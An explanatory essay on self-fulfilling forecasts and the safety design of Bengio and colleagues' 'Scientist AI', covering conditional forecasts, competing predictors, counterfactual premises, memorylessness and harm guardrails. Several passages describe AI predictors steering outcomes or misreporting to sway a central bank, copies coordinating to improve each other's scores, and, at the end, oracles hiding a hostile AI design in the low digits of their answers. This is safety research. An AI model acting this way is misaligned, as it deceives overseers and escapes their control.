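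### Conditional forecasts and competing predictors

Another way to deal with influence is to ask the predictor what will happen under each possible response to its forecast. In the reversed bank example, no single public forecast is correct, but the predictor can still correctly say that the bank will fail with probability 0.30 if the central bank steps in and 0.95 if it withdraws its emergency credit. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecast influences the event only through the response, and the response and the event have no hidden common cause. This guarantee fails if depositors also react directly to the numbers.

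Boeken and colleagues show that the usual scores may not reward a correct conditional forecast even when one exists, because the predictor can influence the decision. Suppose the central bank wants the bank to survive and acts on the forecasts it receives. Honest forecasts lead it to step in, and the predictor's expected logarithmic loss is 0.61 nats. If the predictor falsely claims that stepping in would lead to failure with probability 0.99, the central bank withdraws the credit. The bank then fails 95% of the time, as predicted, and the expected loss is only 0.20 nats. Nobody can check the false claim, because the central bank never stepped in.

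In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes making two or more predictors compete. Each receives its own accuracy score minus its rivals' average accuracy score on the action taken. A more predictable outcome raises every predictor's accuracy score equally, so it gives none of them an advantage. The decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast. If one predictor makes the false claim about the central bank and the other is honest, the central bank steps in, and the dishonest predictor finishes 2.6 nats behind. If both make the false claim, either could win by switching to the truth.

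Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and the predictors are honest about that action. Among scores that don't build in a preference for particular outcomes, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. The main proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough, because if an option is just "step in", a predictor could still influence how the central bank does so.

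Hudson tested zero-sum competition between predictors in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let gradients pass through the decision, so that steering it would improve a model's score. A model trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions it induced, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. When the competing models made slightly different predictions, competition worked faster than stopping the gradient. The test doesn't show whether competition would work for predictors with different information about a real economy.

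### How current forecasting models get their scores

Researchers now train large language models to forecast real events, generally using questions whose answers are already known. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters on 1,028 past events from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each event, the model searched a news archive that ended at the forecast date and gave its probabilities. The training program then scored these against the known outcome using the Brier score, a form of squared error. On a test set of 230 later events, training reduced the average Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626.

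In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues similarly used over 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method that ranks a model's own forecasts on resolved questions by how close they came to the outcomes.

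The date limits are meant to stop the model from looking up the answer. Training on past events also means its predictions can't influence the outcomes, so f′(p) is zero and a proper score again rewards honesty. Ye and colleagues also used past events to choose among saved versions of their model, so their outer selection step couldn't reward influence either.

The training algorithm offers much less protection. Ye and colleagues, Afifi and colleagues, and *Future-as-Label* (2026) all use group relative policy optimization, a policy-gradient method. The method samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Ye and colleagues' analysis of it assumes that the sampled forecasts don't affect the outcome.

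If a company used the same method on live, published forecasts, the result would depend on which forecasts it compared. If it scored several forecasts for one bank against the same outcome, as in Hudson's design, that would cancel much of the benefit of making the outcome predictable. If it compared forecasts across different banks, each with its own published forecast, the method would favour a forecast of 0.95.

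ForecastBench compares models' forecasts with those of a human crowd while the questions are still unresolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model could match the crowd by looking up the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench measures forecasting skill but doesn't test whether a model seeks influence. No published experiment appears to test whether a large language model learns to steer events when its reward depends on live forecasts that people act on.

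Training only on past events, or banning outcome signals as the Scientist AI's designers do, removes the direct reward for steering events. Hudson points out that a model might still learn to steer through generalisation. On past events, a system that reports its best estimate and one that would steer events to make its predictions come true would give the same answers and get the same training scores. They would differ only after release, once their answers could affect events.

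## The first Scientist AI design, February 2025

Training only on past events removes the direct reward for steering, but the predictor may still have several acceptable answers. In the first Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues tried to remove both the reward and the choice. They argued that training should never depend on how the system's answers affect the world, and that each question should have a single correct answer. If an answer could affect the outcome, the question can assume that it doesn't. The system should also remember nothing between questions, so that it can't pursue a plan across them.

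The 2025 design has a "world model", which proposes causal theories to explain the data, and a predictor, called the "inference machine", which uses those theories to estimate probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways of acting on the world. They want to keep the intelligence, eliminate the goals and limit the affordances. A system that can output only its best estimate of a probability has almost no way to act, so any choice it still has between answers matters. Their argument is informal, with no equations or experiments, and they say that how agency might emerge needs more research.

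### A fixed objective and a static data set

During training, the Scientist AI can change only its own parameters, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can earn more reward by changing its surroundings. The Scientist AI trains on a static data set, and its training objective measures how closely its probabilities match the posterior. The objective doesn't depend on what happens to a bank after a forecast, so a forecast that gives a bank run a probability of 0.95 gets no credit for causing the run.

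Bengio and colleagues would even allow reinforcement learning to tune the training settings, as long as every run stays within the computer and the static data. This is safer than the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where learners could change the data they would see later.

The predictor also trains on synthetic examples generated by the world model, so Bengio and colleagues expect computing power, rather than the supply of data, to limit how closely it approaches its target. The counterfactual oracle needed real erasures and had to wait a year for each bank's outcome, whereas the Scientist AI can train on imagined banks immediately. But these examples are only as accurate as the theories used to generate them. If the old records contain few public forecasts of bank failures, training on imagined forecasts won't show how real depositors react.

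A fixed objective also doesn't make every use of the system safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that if users ask for plans to reach a goal, choosing the plans most likely to succeed could resemble reward maximisation and bring back its risks. A plan chosen this way might also exploit a loophole in the safety instructions.

### One valid probability for each question

The probability of a statement y in a context x is the ratio

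P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x).

The prior and the data determine the ratio's numerator and denominator, so there is one correct answer whenever P(x) is above zero. A predictor at the optimum of the training objective must give that answer, so it can't select another for its effect on the world.

But even when a question has one correct probability, publishing that probability can make it inaccurate. Suppose the context says that the bank forecast will be public but doesn't say what it will be. If the system gives a 90% probability to a forecast below 0.5, the only correct answer to the question as asked is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.365. If the scaffold then publishes 0.365, depositors react as they would to any forecast below 0.5, and the bank fails with probability 0.30. If the system had been certain that the forecast would be 0.95, the only correct answer would have been 0.95, and publishing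 it would have made it true. The answer therefore depends on what the system expects its own output to be, unless the question specifies what happens to that output.

Uniqueness also applies only to the target, which the trained network approximates. Bengio and colleagues propose estimating how large the network's errors are and using stricter safety thresholds when they could be large. This protects against ordinary mistakes, but it relies on the error estimates being sound.

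### Questions as if the answer had no influence

One way to specify what happens to the output is to assume it has no influence. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking how likely an event is, assuming that the system's answer is deleted immediately or that some predefined action follows instead. For example, someone could ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody ever reads the forecast, and the answer is 0.20.

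The counterfactual oracle answered the same question, but its operators erased some answers. The Scientist AI's operators needn't erase any, so users receive every forecast that the scaffold releases. The drawback is that ordinary outcomes no longer test the answers. If the system published 0.20 for each of a thousand such banks, about 300 would fail. The operators would see that record whether the system had correctly predicted what would happen without a forecast or had underestimated the risk. To tell which, they would have to withhold some forecasts at random and see how many of those banks failed.

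The design relies on causal models to answer hypothetical questions. Each model divides the world into mechanisms that link a statement to its direct causes, so the system can work out what would follow if one of those causes were different. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system also use hypothetical questions when it designs experiments. These questions would treat the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world, so that its plans wouldn't include tampering with its code or its sources of information.

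Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network would answer as if such a premise were true. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues' *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Bengio and colleagues cite for the idea, proposes tests for language models. One test gives a model an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook, altered so that space has seven dimensions. The model might continue with correct seven-dimensional physics, repeat the original textbook or write science fiction. Similarly, a model told that nobody will read its bank forecast might answer 0.20, or it might answer 0.30 as if the premise were absent. The paper also raises the question of how a model's output changes if the prompt says the model has been destroyed, which is a more extreme version of the same premise.

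### When the premise contradicts what is known

The hypothetical premise doesn't have to be true, but Bengio and colleagues require it to be consistent with what the system already knows. If it isn't, the probability is undefined. The correct answer q has to satisfy

q × P(x) = P(x and y).

If x is impossible, both probabilities are zero and the equation becomes q × 0 = 0, which holds for every q. The training objective therefore does not favour 0.20 over 0.95. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the principle in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They worry that a hidden process inside the network could use this freedom to choose answers based on their effects. The same problem affects the world model, because no theory has a defined probability given impossible evidence.

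In the bank example, the premise that nobody ever reads the forecast may be unlikely but possible. Suppose a fault in the publishing system prevents people from reading one forecast in a million, and the bank fails in 20% of those cases. The joint probability that nobody reads the forecast and the bank fails is then 0.2 in a million, and dividing by one in a million gives 0.20. This answer is well defined but sensitive to small errors. If the network overestimates the joint probability by only 0.75 in a million, the answer becomes 0.95. Bengio and colleagues mention this kind of numerical instability as a possible loophole.

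An unlikely premise can also bring in misleading evidence. Suppose one forecast in a thousand goes unread, half of these because of computer faults and half because a regulator suppressed forecasts about banks in serious trouble. If banks in the first group fail with probability 0.20 and banks in the second with probability 0.60, the probability of failure given that nobody reads the forecast is 0.40. This is the correct conditional probability, but it isn't what the questioner wanted to know. The counterfactual oracle avoided the problem by choosing at random which answers to erase, and the 2026 design does so by treating the release of an answer as an intervention.

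The premise contradicts the context if the context already shows that people have read the forecast. Suppose a journalist repeats the question the day after publication, and the scaffold adds a server log of 40,000 downloads to the context. If the system treats the log as fact and a download as proof that someone read the forecast, the premise has probability zero and the question no longer has a correct answer. A newspaper report that depositors had read the forecast would be less of a problem, because the system is supposed to distinguish what someone wrote from what is true. The report could be wrong, so the premise would be very improbable but still possible.

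Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reject questions with impossible premises. It could reject questions whose premises fall below some small probability, especially if an answer could cause harm, or it could pass those questions to a human. A second instance of the system could also assess the danger of releasing the first one's answer.

Rejecting improbable premises makes hypothetical questions harder to use, however. The more reliably people read the forecasts, and the more the system knows about its own publication, the less probable an unread forecast becomes. In the example where only one forecast in a million goes unread, a guardrail with a threshold of one in 100,000 would reject the bank question, although that question was meant to be the safe one. The operators could prevent this by actually deleting one forecast in 10,000 at random. Users would hardly notice, and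 the premise would stay above the threshold. Most unread forecasts would also be unread for a reason unrelated to the bank. Bengio and colleagues don't propose this, but it would be an easy way to combine their design with the older one.

The 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues keeps the condition that the context must have some chance of being true.

### No memory between questions

An agent that pursues a goal over time needs to keep track of the goal and its own situation. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the Scientist AI to start fresh with every question. Two identical questions should get the same answer, whatever anyone asked in between, and any internal process for reading a long question resets before the next one. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the aim as a "memoryless and state-less AI".

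In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made statelessness part of the definition of a predictor. Its output may depend only on the current question, consisting of x and y, and it has no writable memory that carries over between evaluations during deployment.

This makes long plans harder to carry out. Suppose a predictor published an alarming bank forecast on Monday to make Thursday's question about the currency easier to answer. On Thursday it would have no internal record of the forecast or the reason for it, so it couldn't adjust the plan to what had happened since.

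Statelessness doesn't prevent a fixed bias, though. The network can't write to its parameters, but it uses the same ones for every question. If training produced a network that exaggerated the danger to every shaky bank, it would do so each time without remembering anything. Training and checks on the answers have to guard against such a bias.

Questions can also carry information from one day to the next. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the text of a question. They suggested leaving out any reference to the AI or, where that is impossible, stating that the AI is disconnected from the world. In the bank example, Thursday's question might have to mention that depositors withdrew a lot of money on Tuesday. The operators could leave out the forecast that caused the withdrawals, but a capable system might guess there had been one.

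Users can also undo the protection deliberately. If the scaffold feeds the system's answers and new observations back into its next question, the combined system has a memory even though the predictor doesn't. Bengio and colleagues say this would be a way to turn the Scientist AI into an agent, which they want to avoid when using it as a pure predictor.

### Whether the answer describes the reader's world

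Heitzig objects that asking what would happen if nobody read the answer may be irrelevant to the person who reads it. The person asking intended to read the forecast of 0.20 from the start, and once anyone reads it, the premise is false. If the outcome depends on what readers come to believe, Heitzig argues, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in.

How much this matters depends on the question. If a chemist asks whether a molecule is stable at room temperature, the probability is the same whether or not the chemist reads the answer, because the molecule's stability doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. In such cases, Heitzig's own method for questions about a world that includes the answer reduces to the ordinary probability. The false premise therefore causes no error here, and many questions scientists would want to ask are like this.

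Whether a question is safe from the objection depends on both its subject and who will act on the answer. If the chemist asks whether a company will be selling the molecule in five years, a discouraging answer could end the research that would have led to a product. If a depositor with a small account asks whether the bank will fail and tells nobody, the answer will hardly affect whether it does.

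For the public bank forecast, the gap between 0.20 and the true 0.30 does little harm, since depositors react in the same way to both numbers. The problem is more serious for a weaker bank. Suppose it would fail with probability 0.55 if nobody published a forecast, but a published forecast of 0.5 or more would start a run that raised the probability to 0.95. The system correctly answers the hypothetical question with 0.55. If the scaffold publishes that number, it starts the run, and the forecast is then 40 percentage points too low. This happens even though the system had no choice between answers and no reason to cause a run.

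The objection is weaker when the reader is deciding whether to act. A central bank considering whether to offer emergency credit may well want to know what would happen if it did nothing. It can ask for one prediction that assumes it does nothing and another that assumes it offers the credit. The answers can still inform the decision, even though at most one of the assumptions will turn out to be true.

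The same applies to one of the main uses Bengio proposes for the system, blocking harmful actions by other AIs. Suppose an agent proposes an action that would cause harm with probability 0.9 if carried out, and the guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.1. If the guardrail had to predict whether the harm would actually happen, no estimate would be correct. An estimate of 0.9 would block the action and prevent the harm, while an estimate of zero would let the action go ahead and probably cause harm. The operators need the probability of harm if the action went ahead regardless of the estimate, which is 0.9.

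But readers of a public bank forecast usually want to know what will happen now that the forecast is public. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues changed their approach so that the predictor could answer questions about the effects of its own published answers.

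## What stands in for the removed answer

The 2026 design still needs a world without the answer, because its guardrail compares what would happen if the scaffold released a forecast with what would happen if it didn't. Depositors who get no forecast may see a blank space in a weekly bulletin, or they may have an ordinary day on which nobody expected a forecast, and how likely the bank is to fail depends on which of these happens. The null action is whatever happens in place of the answer.

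### Four kinds of "no influence"

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested two null actions, in which someone either deletes the output immediately or takes a "predefined mitigating action". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues used two others, in which the scaffold either withholds a single answer or withholds every answer for as long as the system is in use.

Deleting the answer only prevents people from reading it. Someone still asked the question, and anyone who knew about it still knows. If a treasurer asked in private, nobody misses the answer and the bank fails with probability 0.20. If the forecast was due in a weekly bulletin, depositors notice the gap and may suspect that someone suppressed bad news. Suppose their withdrawals then raise the probability to 0.50. The instruction "assume the answer is deleted" doesn't specify which case applies. If the predictor considers both equally likely,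 the correct answer is 0.35, which isn't the probability of failure in either case.

The question can assume a mitigating action, which holds the response to the forecast fixed. For example, it might assume that the central bank guarantees all deposits that morning, whatever the forecast. Unlike with deletion, people can make this premise true by taking the action, so the answer can still apply after they have read it. This holds only if the forecast affects depositors solely through the central bank's response, as with the conditional forecasts that Boeken and colleagues studied. An unexpected guarantee could also frighten depositors, and the predictor would have to allow for that.

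When the scaffold withholds a single answer, it still releases the others by the usual rule, so depositors see forecasts for other banks and "noprediction" for this one. If it withholds every answer from the start, nobody comes to expect forecasts, so nobody notices that one is missing. But that world differs more from the actual one. For example, if one of last year's forecasts persuaded the bank to raise capital, the bank never raised it in the world without forecasts. Other copies of the system might also still be answering.

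The table gives each case an invented but plausible probability of failure.

| Null action | What it holds fixed | What depositors notice | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a forecast nobody expected | Everything else | Nothing | 0.20 |
| Deleting a forecast that was due | Everything else | A gap in the bulletin | 0.50 |
| Guaranteeing deposits | The central bank's response | The guarantee | 0.05 |
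| Withholding this answer | The rule for all other answers | "noprediction" for one bank | 0.50 |
| Withholding every answer for good | The world up to the system's release | Nothing | 0.35 |

### What depositors learn from a gap

The counterfactual oracle's operators erased forecasts at random, so a missing forecast was no evidence about the bank. But a guardrail withholds a forecast because of the harm it would do, so depositors who know this can learn something about the bank from a missing forecast.

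Suppose the system covers 100 banks. Ninety are sound and fail with probability 0.02, ten are shaky and fail with probability 0.20, and the guardrail withholds the forecasts for exactly those ten. A depositor who knows nothing about a particular bank should put its chance of failure at about 0.04. Seeing "noprediction" should raise that to 0.20, so the depositor learns almost as much from the missing forecast as from the forecast itself.

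Treating the silence as an intervention doesn't solve this. The clause do(Q̃ = noprediction) stops the predictor from taking the silence as evidence about the bank's accounts. But the depositors in the predictor's model don't know the silence was imposed from outside, so they react as they would to any other silence. An accurate predictor has to include their suspicion in its estimate.

The operators could weaken the signal by also withholding a random tenth of the sound banks' forecasts. Nine of the nineteen gaps would then belong to sound banks, and a gap would imply a failure probability of about 0.11. The drawback is that nobody could read those nine harmless forecasts.

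### The guardrail formula

Bengio and colleagues measure the harm from releasing an answer q as

max(0, logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = noprediction))).

H is a harmful event that the designers specify, and c is the context at the time, which can include earlier questions. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Taking the maximum with zero makes an answer that reduces the risk count the same as one that leaves it unchanged. If the result is at or above a threshold α, the scaffold releases "noprediction" instead of q.

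If H is the bank's failure and α is 0.5, the scaffold withholds any forecast that multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.65 or more. The result depends on how withholding the forecast would affect the bank.

| Forecast | Probability of failure after release | Increase if silence gives 0.20 | Increase if silence gives 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.54 (withhold) | 0 (release) |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.33 (withhold) | 2.94 (withhold) |

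The forecast of 0.30 has the same effect on the bank in both columns. The scaffold withholds it if depositors wouldn't miss it and releases it if its absence would alarm them. That seems sensible, since the forecast is the safer option in the second case, but it makes the decision very sensitive to the estimate for silence. If that estimate were 0.21 instead of 0.20, the increase would be 0.48 and the scaffold would release the forecast.

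That estimate is hard to get right. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating what would happen if the system gave a particular answer is still an open problem, and estimating the effect of giving no answer is the same kind of problem. A system that rarely withholds forecasts also provides few examples of how people react when it does.

Designers also can't ensure safety just by assuming the worst, because overestimating the harm from release makes the scaffold withhold more often, while overestimating the harm from silence makes it release more often. Setting α low to allow for errors, as Bengio and colleagues recommend, is a precaution only where silence is the safer option.

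The guardrail's pattern of withholding forecasts also affects the baseline. If withholding a forecast alarms depositors, the formula allows the milder forecasts, such as 0.30, to be released. The forecasts still withheld are then those that would have done more damage, and depositors who work this out have more reason to run when a bank's forecast is missing.

The 2025 guardrail used an absolute limit on the probability of harm, so nobody had to specify what would happen if the AI gave no answer. But an absolute limit also counts harm that would have happened anyway against the answer. With a limit of 0.25, the guardrail would block the forecast of 0.30 even when giving no answer would leave the bank with a 0.50 chance of failing.

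### One answer or the whole deployment

Researchers who study side effects in AI agents have had to make a similar choice. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for getting agents to carry out tasks without needless damage, such as breaking a vase in their way. The method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the world has moved from a baseline. The paper compares three baselines, each with a counterpart in forecasting.

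The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Measuring against it can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. In a toy sushi restaurant, agents with some of these penalties took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. A forecaster judged against this baseline would be penalized for changes in the economy. Suppose the bank's failure probability was 0.10 when the system started and a recession has since raised it to 0.20. Releasing the forecast of 0.30 would then count as an increase of 1.35 in log-odds instead of 0.54.

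The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything, which corresponds to never giving any answer. This baseline can lead an agent to undo the good it has done. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. *Low impact agency* (2023) similarly warns that this baseline requires an agent to reverse its earlier actions as far as possible, regardless of the harm this causes. The Scientist AI's guardrail has no reason to undo a rescue, because it counts only increases in harm and can only withhold answers.

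The guardrail uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which departs from the real world only at the agent's latest action, so it removes one answer and keeps the history. This baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in Krakovna and colleagues' small simulations, but damage from earlier actions becomes part of it. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, by the time the vase breaks, the comparison world contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by projecting both worlds forward from the moment of the action. The guardrail can do the same for a single answer, because H can be a later event such as failure within the year.

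But looking ahead doesn't stop small increases from accumulating. Suppose a bank's depositors lose confidence with every bulletin, and each of five bulletins adds 0.4 to the log-odds of failure. Every increase is below the threshold of 0.5, so the scaffold releases all five, and the probability of failure rises from 0.20 to 0.65. This happens because the guardrail compares releasing each bulletin with staying silent at that point, when the earlier bulletins have already weakened the bank.

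Bengio and colleagues therefore use the other baseline to define a dangerous predictor. They write γ_Q for the predictor with its guardrail and measure the harm of the whole deployment as

max(0, logit Pₙ(H | do(Q̃ = γ_Q)) − logit Pₙ(H | do(Q̃ ≡ noprediction))),

where the last clause means that the system never answers anything. A predictor is dangerous if this exceeds a second threshold, A_safe. The formula uses the posterior Pₙ instead of the predictor's own estimates, so a predictor can't pass by underestimating the harm it does. In the five-bulletin example the total is 2.0.

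They acknowledge that the rule for single answers doesn't guarantee the result for the whole deployment. Even a perfect predictor could release many individually acceptable answers that together do too much harm. Their safety argument needs the posterior's own guarded deployment to stay within A_safe, and they say someone must check or assume this for each harmful event and each way of using the system. One remedy is to divide a total allowance among the releases, if the designers can show how the separate effects combine. If the effects add up, a total of 0.5 spread over ten forecasts would allow 0.05 each. No single forecast could then raise the bank's failure probability from 0.20 to more than about 0.21, and that limit would rule out most forecasts that depositors care about.

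The two baselines can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose banks hold more capital because they know the system will publish forecasts about them. Publishing then makes bank failures rarer overall, even though each forecast for a shaky bank is worse for that bank than no forecast. The per-answer comparison keeps the publishing rule in place for all other answers, so it misses the rule's benefit. The whole-deployment comparison includes that benefit, but nobody can observe its baseline, because operators can't rerun the year without the system. They can test the effect of withholding a single forecast by withholding some at random.

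### When silence does harm

Bengio and colleagues say their formula assumes that withholding is the conservative option and that abstaining leads to inaction. They say the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky. If the guardrail checks an agent's actions, the agent needs a cautious default action.

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. If the agent's effects are compared with that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) likewise calls the design of safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control an open problem. Experts could write a safe default policy for each task, but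 this takes time and isn't always feasible.

Medicine has the same problem. Suppose a hospital asks how likely it is that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the doctors get no estimate, they wait for laboratory results and the patient dies with probability 0.30. A good estimate leads to early treatment and lowers this to 0.10. A poor one leads them to focus on the wrong illness and raises it to 0.35. With death as the harmful event and α at 0.5, the guardrail releases the poor estimate too, because it adds only 0.23 to the log-odds of death compared with giving no estimate, which is already dangerous.

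Lowering α to 0.2 would block the poor estimate, but it would also block more answers whose danger the predictor had overestimated, and those patients would go back to waiting. At α = 0, the rule as written withholds every answer, including the estimate that would have saved the patient, because an increase of zero meets the threshold.

A narrow definition of harm can cause the opposite error. Suppose the designers list only injury from unnecessary treatment. The good estimate raises that risk from 0.02 to 0.05, an increase of 0.95 in log-odds, so the scaffold withholds it even though it would have cut the risk of death by two thirds. Including deaths from delayed treatment in H would correct this, but the designers would first have to recognise that withholding an estimate can lead to deaths.

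### Who chooses the default

Bengio and colleagues regard the choices of H and A_safe as decisions about values that people should make. They call choosing the right harmful event very difficult and don't try to settle it. Choosing the null action is a similar decision, and whoever writes the scaffold makes part of it. An abstention can trigger a "safe fallback policy", and the 2025 paper mentions handing the task to a simpler AI with narrower limits or deferring to a human. For the bank, the fallback might be a call to the regulator or a standard notice giving the average failure rate for all banks. Depositors would react differently to each, so each would give the guardrail a different baseline.

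Each of these defaults favors some of the people affected over others. Silence is better for the bank's owners and for depositors who would have been too slow to withdraw their money in a run. It's worse for depositors who would have acted on a warning and who lose money if the bank fails anyway. A regulator who wants as few failures as possible might prefer silence for this bank and publication for banks in general. The predictor can estimate how likely the bank is to fail under each default, but those estimates don't determine whose losses should count for more.

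A fixed rule for selecting answers doesn't avoid the problem either. Heitzig proposes that an oracle report a range of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves the oracle no discretion. The rule starts from the probability of the event if the oracle gave no answer, which Heitzig calls a "no-information baseline", and every range it can produce includes that probability. For simple questions, under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the bank's chance of failure without a bulletin is 0.20, the range is 0.20 to 0.30. If a missing bulletin would alarm depositors and raise that chance to 0.50, the range is 0.50 to 0.95, and publishing it starts the run. The oracle chooses neither range, but the people who decided to publish a bulletin every Monday helped determine which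 one it reports.

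## Other copies and earlier versions of the system

Removing one answer leaves all the others in place, whichever null action the designers choose. Depositors who never see this forecast may still read one that the same model gave to a different newspaper, remember one from last year's version, or hear about one from a rival company's system trained on much the same data.

Suppose a newspaper and a broadcaster each run a copy of the Scientist AI. Someone asks the newspaper's copy how likely the bank is to fail if nobody reads that copy's answer. The correct answer is 0.20 if the broadcaster publishes nothing, and 0.30 if the broadcaster publishes a forecast of 0.30. If the broadcaster publishes 0.95, the run happens anyway, and the correct answer is 0.95.

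The newspaper's copy therefore has to predict the broadcaster's forecast. If both copies have the same parameters and get the same question, the broadcaster's forecast will match whatever number the newspaper's copy computes, so either 0.30 or 0.95 would prove correct. The assumption that nobody reads the answer was meant to remove this choice between self-fulfilling predictions, but adding a second copy reintroduces it.

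A single copy that answers a series of questions has a similar problem. If a bulletin appears every Monday, deleting one forecast leaves 51 others that year. The predictor cannot change the forecasts already published, including those from earlier versions of the system, and a question based on the assumption that they were never published would contradict its own context. But the same network will produce the future forecasts, so the predictor has to predict its own later answers in order to predict the bank's future.

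### Causal, evidential and coordinated links

The broadcaster's forecast affects the bank through the people who hear it. This causal link exists whether or not the two systems are similar. An evidential link exists when one copy's answer reveals what another's will be. Two calculators of the same model give the same result for the same sum although no signal passes between them, so anyone who reads one knows what the other shows. Copies coordinate if they choose answers that improve one another's scores or serve a shared goal. Unlike causal and evidential links, coordination requires the copies to have something to gain.

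Erasing an answer prevents it from influencing readers but doesn't remove any of these links. The argument for Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle relies on the expected outcome being the same whatever the answer was, once the operators have erased it. This is no longer true when an identical copy exists. If the erased answer was 0.95, the copy probably gave the same answer, and the public heard the copy's answer. The erased answer is therefore correlated with a bank run that it didn't cause.

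Setting the answer from outside removes the evidential link, because a number imposed with do(...) is not evidence about the bank's accounts or about what other copies have computed. The causal link remains because the broadcaster's forecast still starts the bank run. Coordination also remains possible, since changing one answer doesn't change what the copies stand to gain from their other answers.

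Which copies and versions a single intervention affects depends on what counts as the same answer. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues define one released answer, Q̃(y | x), for each combination of statement, context and training data set. Taken literally, this definition means that setting the answer to "noprediction" stops every copy given exactly the same statement and context from releasing a prediction. It doesn't stop a copy whose context contains one more sentence, or an earlier version trained on a smaller data set.

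Suppose 10,000 depositors privately ask whether the bank will fail, and each mentions their own account balance, so that all 10,000 questions are different. If everyone hears 0.95 and withdraws, the log-odds of failure rise by 4.33, or about 0.0004 per answer on average. The guardrail assesses each answer with the release rule for all the others unchanged, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would flag none of them. The effects of these answers could add up in an afternoon, much faster than those of the weekly bulletins in the previous section.

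### Counterfactual oracles that improve each other's scores

Copies can also make counterfactual oracles unsafe. Suppose two of them make forecasts about the same bank, and the operators of each erase one answer in a hundred, using separate random draws. Each oracle is scored only when its own answer is erased, but in 99% of those cases the public can still read the other's forecast.

| The other oracle's forecast | Probability of failure when this oracle is scored | Best answer | Expected loss (nats) |
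|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Always erased at the same time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If both oracles forecast 0.30, neither can improve its own score by changing its answer. The same is true if both forecast 0.94, but then both score much better. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes has no reason to move from 0.30 to 0.94, because its published forecasts never affect its own score. But two oracles that treat their choices as linked would both forecast 0.94, because each one's published forecast would frighten depositors and so improve the other's score.

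The table's last row shows a partial remedy, in which both operators use the same random draw. Each oracle is then scored only in a world without either forecast, and 0.20 is again the only best answer. With separate draws, both answers disappear together only once in 10,000 questions. Separate draws would also be a problem in training, because each oracle would learn from outcomes that the other had influenced.

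Armstrong described a more dangerous version of this exchange in a 2019 post, *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Each oracle's message contains a hidden design for a hostile AI that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. If people read one oracle's message and build the AI, the other oracle benefits whenever its own answer is erased. The design could go in the least significant digits of an answer, where it would reduce accuracy only slightly. Even oracles limited to short answers could do this together, with each supplying a piece of the design.

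*"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) describes acausal trade as a deal between agents that can't interact causally. The oracles' exchange resembles this, since they never need to communicate. But it isn't completely acausal, because the hostile AI could probably find out what each oracle had said and reward only those that cooperated, so a method Armstrong had earlier suggested for preventing acausal trade doesn't work here.

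Building only one oracle doesn't solve the problem either, unless the oracle is sure that it's the only one. Otherwise it could propose an AI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same. A shared erasure has this problem too if the oracle doubts that every other oracle is included.

Making the oracle reason only about what its answer causes also isn't enough, because the other oracle may reason differently. If the other oracle has committed to publishing the dangerous message, the first oracle expects to be scored in a world that the resulting AI controls. Its best answer is then whatever that AI has arranged to reward, which can be another dangerous message.

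In Armstrong's proposed solution, the oracle first assumes that it and every copy or simulation of it will give a fixed default answer, and works out how the other oracles would respond. It then chooses its best answer given their responses, as though its choice revealed nothing about theirs. The other oracles get nothing in return for a dangerous message, so the trade fails.

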